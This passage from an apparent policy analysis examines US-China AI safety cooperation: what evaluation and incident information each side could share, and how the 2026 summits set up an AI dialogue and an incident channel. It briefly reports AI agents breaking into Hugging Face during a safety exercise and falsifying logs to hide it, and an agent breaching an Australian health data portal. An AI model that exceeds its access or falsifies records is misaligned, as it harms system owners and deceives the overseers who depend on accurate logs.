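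They then graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Strong meant that most or all of the passages agreed, moderate meant partial agreement with clear differences, and weak meant that most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two of them graded each subject separately and discussed any disagreements, but did not calculate how often they had agreed at first.

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
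|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity, systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Evaluations, red-teaming, outside audits, registration of models, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, risk assessments, disclosure of information, among others |

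The strong overlaps are not very informative, since no government wants unreliable AI. Dangerous capabilities are more interesting because the two countries had different reasons for testing them. CAICT's benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet. A model that refused to discuss a poison could pass the Chinese test, but an American tester would still want to know whether a determined person could get useful help from it.

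The evidence is also old. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the Shanghai framework and CAICT's newer tests, so the two countries' testers probably have more in common now. Many of the American passages came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some continuity, but a Chinese negotiator who relied on their table could misjudge the current American position.

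They recommend a different forum for each group of subjects. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous abilities and how to keep those abilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies would cover the safety of commercial products, including reliability and red-teaming. C2PA, an industry coalition on labelling AI-generated media, could invite Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them. Track 2 meetings would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size.

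The two papers conflict less than they seem to on the first of these. Bucknall and colleagues see the greatest danger of leaks in tests for weapons-related abilities, but two governments can agree that developers must test whether a model helps people make pathogens, and on what result should stop a release, without showing each other the test questions.

### Three projects, from easy to nearly impossible

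Bucknall and colleagues discuss incident definitions and evaluations. Their criteria work just as well for research on a model's internals, which is not one of their four areas.

| Risk | Shared vocabulary for incidents | Common evaluation method | Joint work on a closed model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best AI more capable | No | Perhaps slightly, if developers train for the test | Possibly, since understanding a model can help to improve it |
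| Helps the rival more | No | Yes, if it includes ways to get a model's best performance | Yes, if only one side opens its model |
| Exposes other secrets | Not the definitions, though actual reports might | Yes for hacking or weapons, hardly for bias or honesty | Depends on what the model has learned |
| Gives the partner a chance to do harm | Almost none | Little from a shared set of questions, more from joint testing | A great deal, including theft of the model |

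An incident vocabulary is the easiest of the three, but people would still have to agree on what it covers. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked several experts which events one government should report to the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested reporting an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

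Triolo's definition would require a phone call if an American AI agent got into a Chinese health portal but did no damage, while Chan's probably would not. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would also separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A Chinese official might count a chatbot that contradicts Beijing's position on Taiwan as an AI *anquan* incident. Negotiators could settle which incidents require a call without learning anything about how the other side builds its models.

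An evaluation method is harder for the two sides to share, because testers have to get the best performance out of a model to find out the worst it can do. Models did much better on many tasks, for instance, when told to "think step by step", and that instruction is now built into some reasoning models. An unpublished technique of this kind would be valuable to a rival. A rival could also use a good hacking test to check whether its own model was getting better at hacking. These objections hardly apply to tests of honesty or bias, or to research on detecting when a model has seen the test questions in training.

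Some early experiments suggest that testers could also run an evaluation in a secure environment that keeps the questions private. An American nonprofit might then be able to test Z.ai's next model without showing Z.ai the questions, though it would still need a lawyer to check the export rules.

Research on a closed model's internals is the hardest kind to share. If Anthropic invited the Shanghai AI Laboratory to look for signs of deception inside Claude, the visitors would need the model's weights or something close to them, and anyone who copied the weights could run Claude themselves. Anthropic doesn't even let Chinese-owned companies use Claude, so it is very unlikely to let Chinese researchers study the model's internals.

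The two sides can instead get much of the benefit by developing a method on open models, publishing it, and each applying it privately to their own systems. GRAM and REX both grew out of one published technique without anyone sharing a closed model. But the visitors would still have to take Anthropic's word on whether Claude was deceptive. Verification research might eventually solve that problem.

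### The case for sharing

Supporters of cooperation rely on three premises:

1. An AI accident in one country can harm the other.
2. Neither country can prevent this alone.
3. Some safety knowledge protects both countries without giving away much else.

The breach in Australia is good evidence for the first premise, since an American company's agent got into a foreign government's system. It is weaker evidence that an accident could be disastrous. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects AI mistakes to cost lives repeatedly until a catastrophe makes everyone reconsider. But he said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that people should do this "homework" first.

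The second premise is fairly convincing for accidents that spread over the internet, because Beijing can regulate DeepSeek but not OpenAI. A sceptic could reply that each country can defend its own networks. This may persuade officials who think China could deal with a rogue system by shutting off the internet. A shutdown would work against a foreign system too, but it would do enormous harm to everyone else online.

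The third premise has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were safer if Soviet bombs had the devices.

A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army. That is a good reason to be careful about sharing training methods, but it doesn't justify refusing to agree on what counts as an incident or to publish an honesty test.

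The same paper shows that much cooperation happens without anyone's permission. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it has stayed first since. But most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

### Two charges against the talks

President Trump argued against opening up after he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

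The argument against exchanges is that America is ahead, that exchanges would help China catch up, and that the lead protects Americans better than any exchange could. The size of the lead is uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that the United States has an advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. Whether an exchange would help China depends on what is shared. Sharing a training method might help, but the experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation at all.

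Bessent has drawn the opposite conclusion from the American lead, saying in May that the two countries could talk about AI safety because the United States was ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump was talking about technology and Bessent about rules. They will be harder to reconcile if American officials start telling Chinese officials how they test models. McGuire's position is perhaps the most useful for negotiators. He thinks talks can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, but that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

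Chinese critics accuse Americans of talking about safety in order to contain China, which was also a common response to Amodei's essay. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said before the summit that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning, and that it would tighten its controls anyway.

The prediction about controls was correct. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Trump met Xi again three days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent defended chip restrictions in the same interview in which he announced an understanding on military AI. A Chinese official could easily see the restrictions and the understanding as parts of a single policy.

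But the charge concerns American motives, and a government that wants to hold China back can also want to know when a Chinese AI agent has escaped. Beijing evidently sees some value in the talks despite its suspicions. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, although he wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

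### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima late in 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the Geneva channel then lapsed when the American administration changed.

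The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026, during which Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. Five days later, Guo said only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A protocol would contain rules, whereas a dialogue might lead only to more talks.

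Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Responsibility for the AI talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The AI talks may last longer as a result, because both governments badly want the trade talks to continue, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt discussions about rogue agents.

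Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they agreed. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet includes the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The fact sheet says the leaders agreed on the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but continued to call the technology AI.

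Bessent has since given details about the dialogue that are in neither text. He suggested it could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, which is close to what Siddiqui and colleagues recommended. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives much the same account of his remarks.

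This is the official proposal closest to what safety researchers do, but it could mean very different things. Officials might compare rules on when a developer must test a model and who sees the results, which Bucknall and colleagues would count as a protocol and consider low-risk. If officials compared methods for testing hacking ability, American agencies would have good reason to be cautious.

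Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human. If he was right, this goes well beyond the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but does not mention the military.

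### What is in writing, and who was in the room

| Point | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Written fact sheet, September | Written list, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written fact sheet, September | Written list, September |
| Date of the next exchange | "By November 2026", in writing | "In November 2026", in writing |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Written fact sheet, September | Ministry respects the American wording but doesn't adopt it |
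| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, 10 November | None known |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Xi's general remark about human control |

Both governments have committed in writing to talk and to set up a channel. Exchanging testing practices would matter most for safety research, but the only evidence that they will do so is one American official's description of what he expected.

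It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. The Korea Times took the American wording to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, both governments could say they had kept the date without holding a working session for specialists to compare tests. There seems to have been no public report of such a session by late November. China's commerce ministry announced a meeting on farm trade that the September summit had helped set up, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The ministry's silence about AI is weak evidence that no session took place, since governments have more reason to keep quiet about rogue AI agents than about farm products.

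No AI lab is known to have taken part in the talks either, and neither September text mentions companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, which was the closest thing to industry involvement. But Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and nobody has reported that he joined the AI talks. DeepSeek or OpenAI may have briefed its own government in private.

The incident channel can't work for long without the labs. If an agent escaped from a lab in Hangzhou and the company kept quiet, the Chinese government would have nothing to report to the US. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on which ones to share with each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it.
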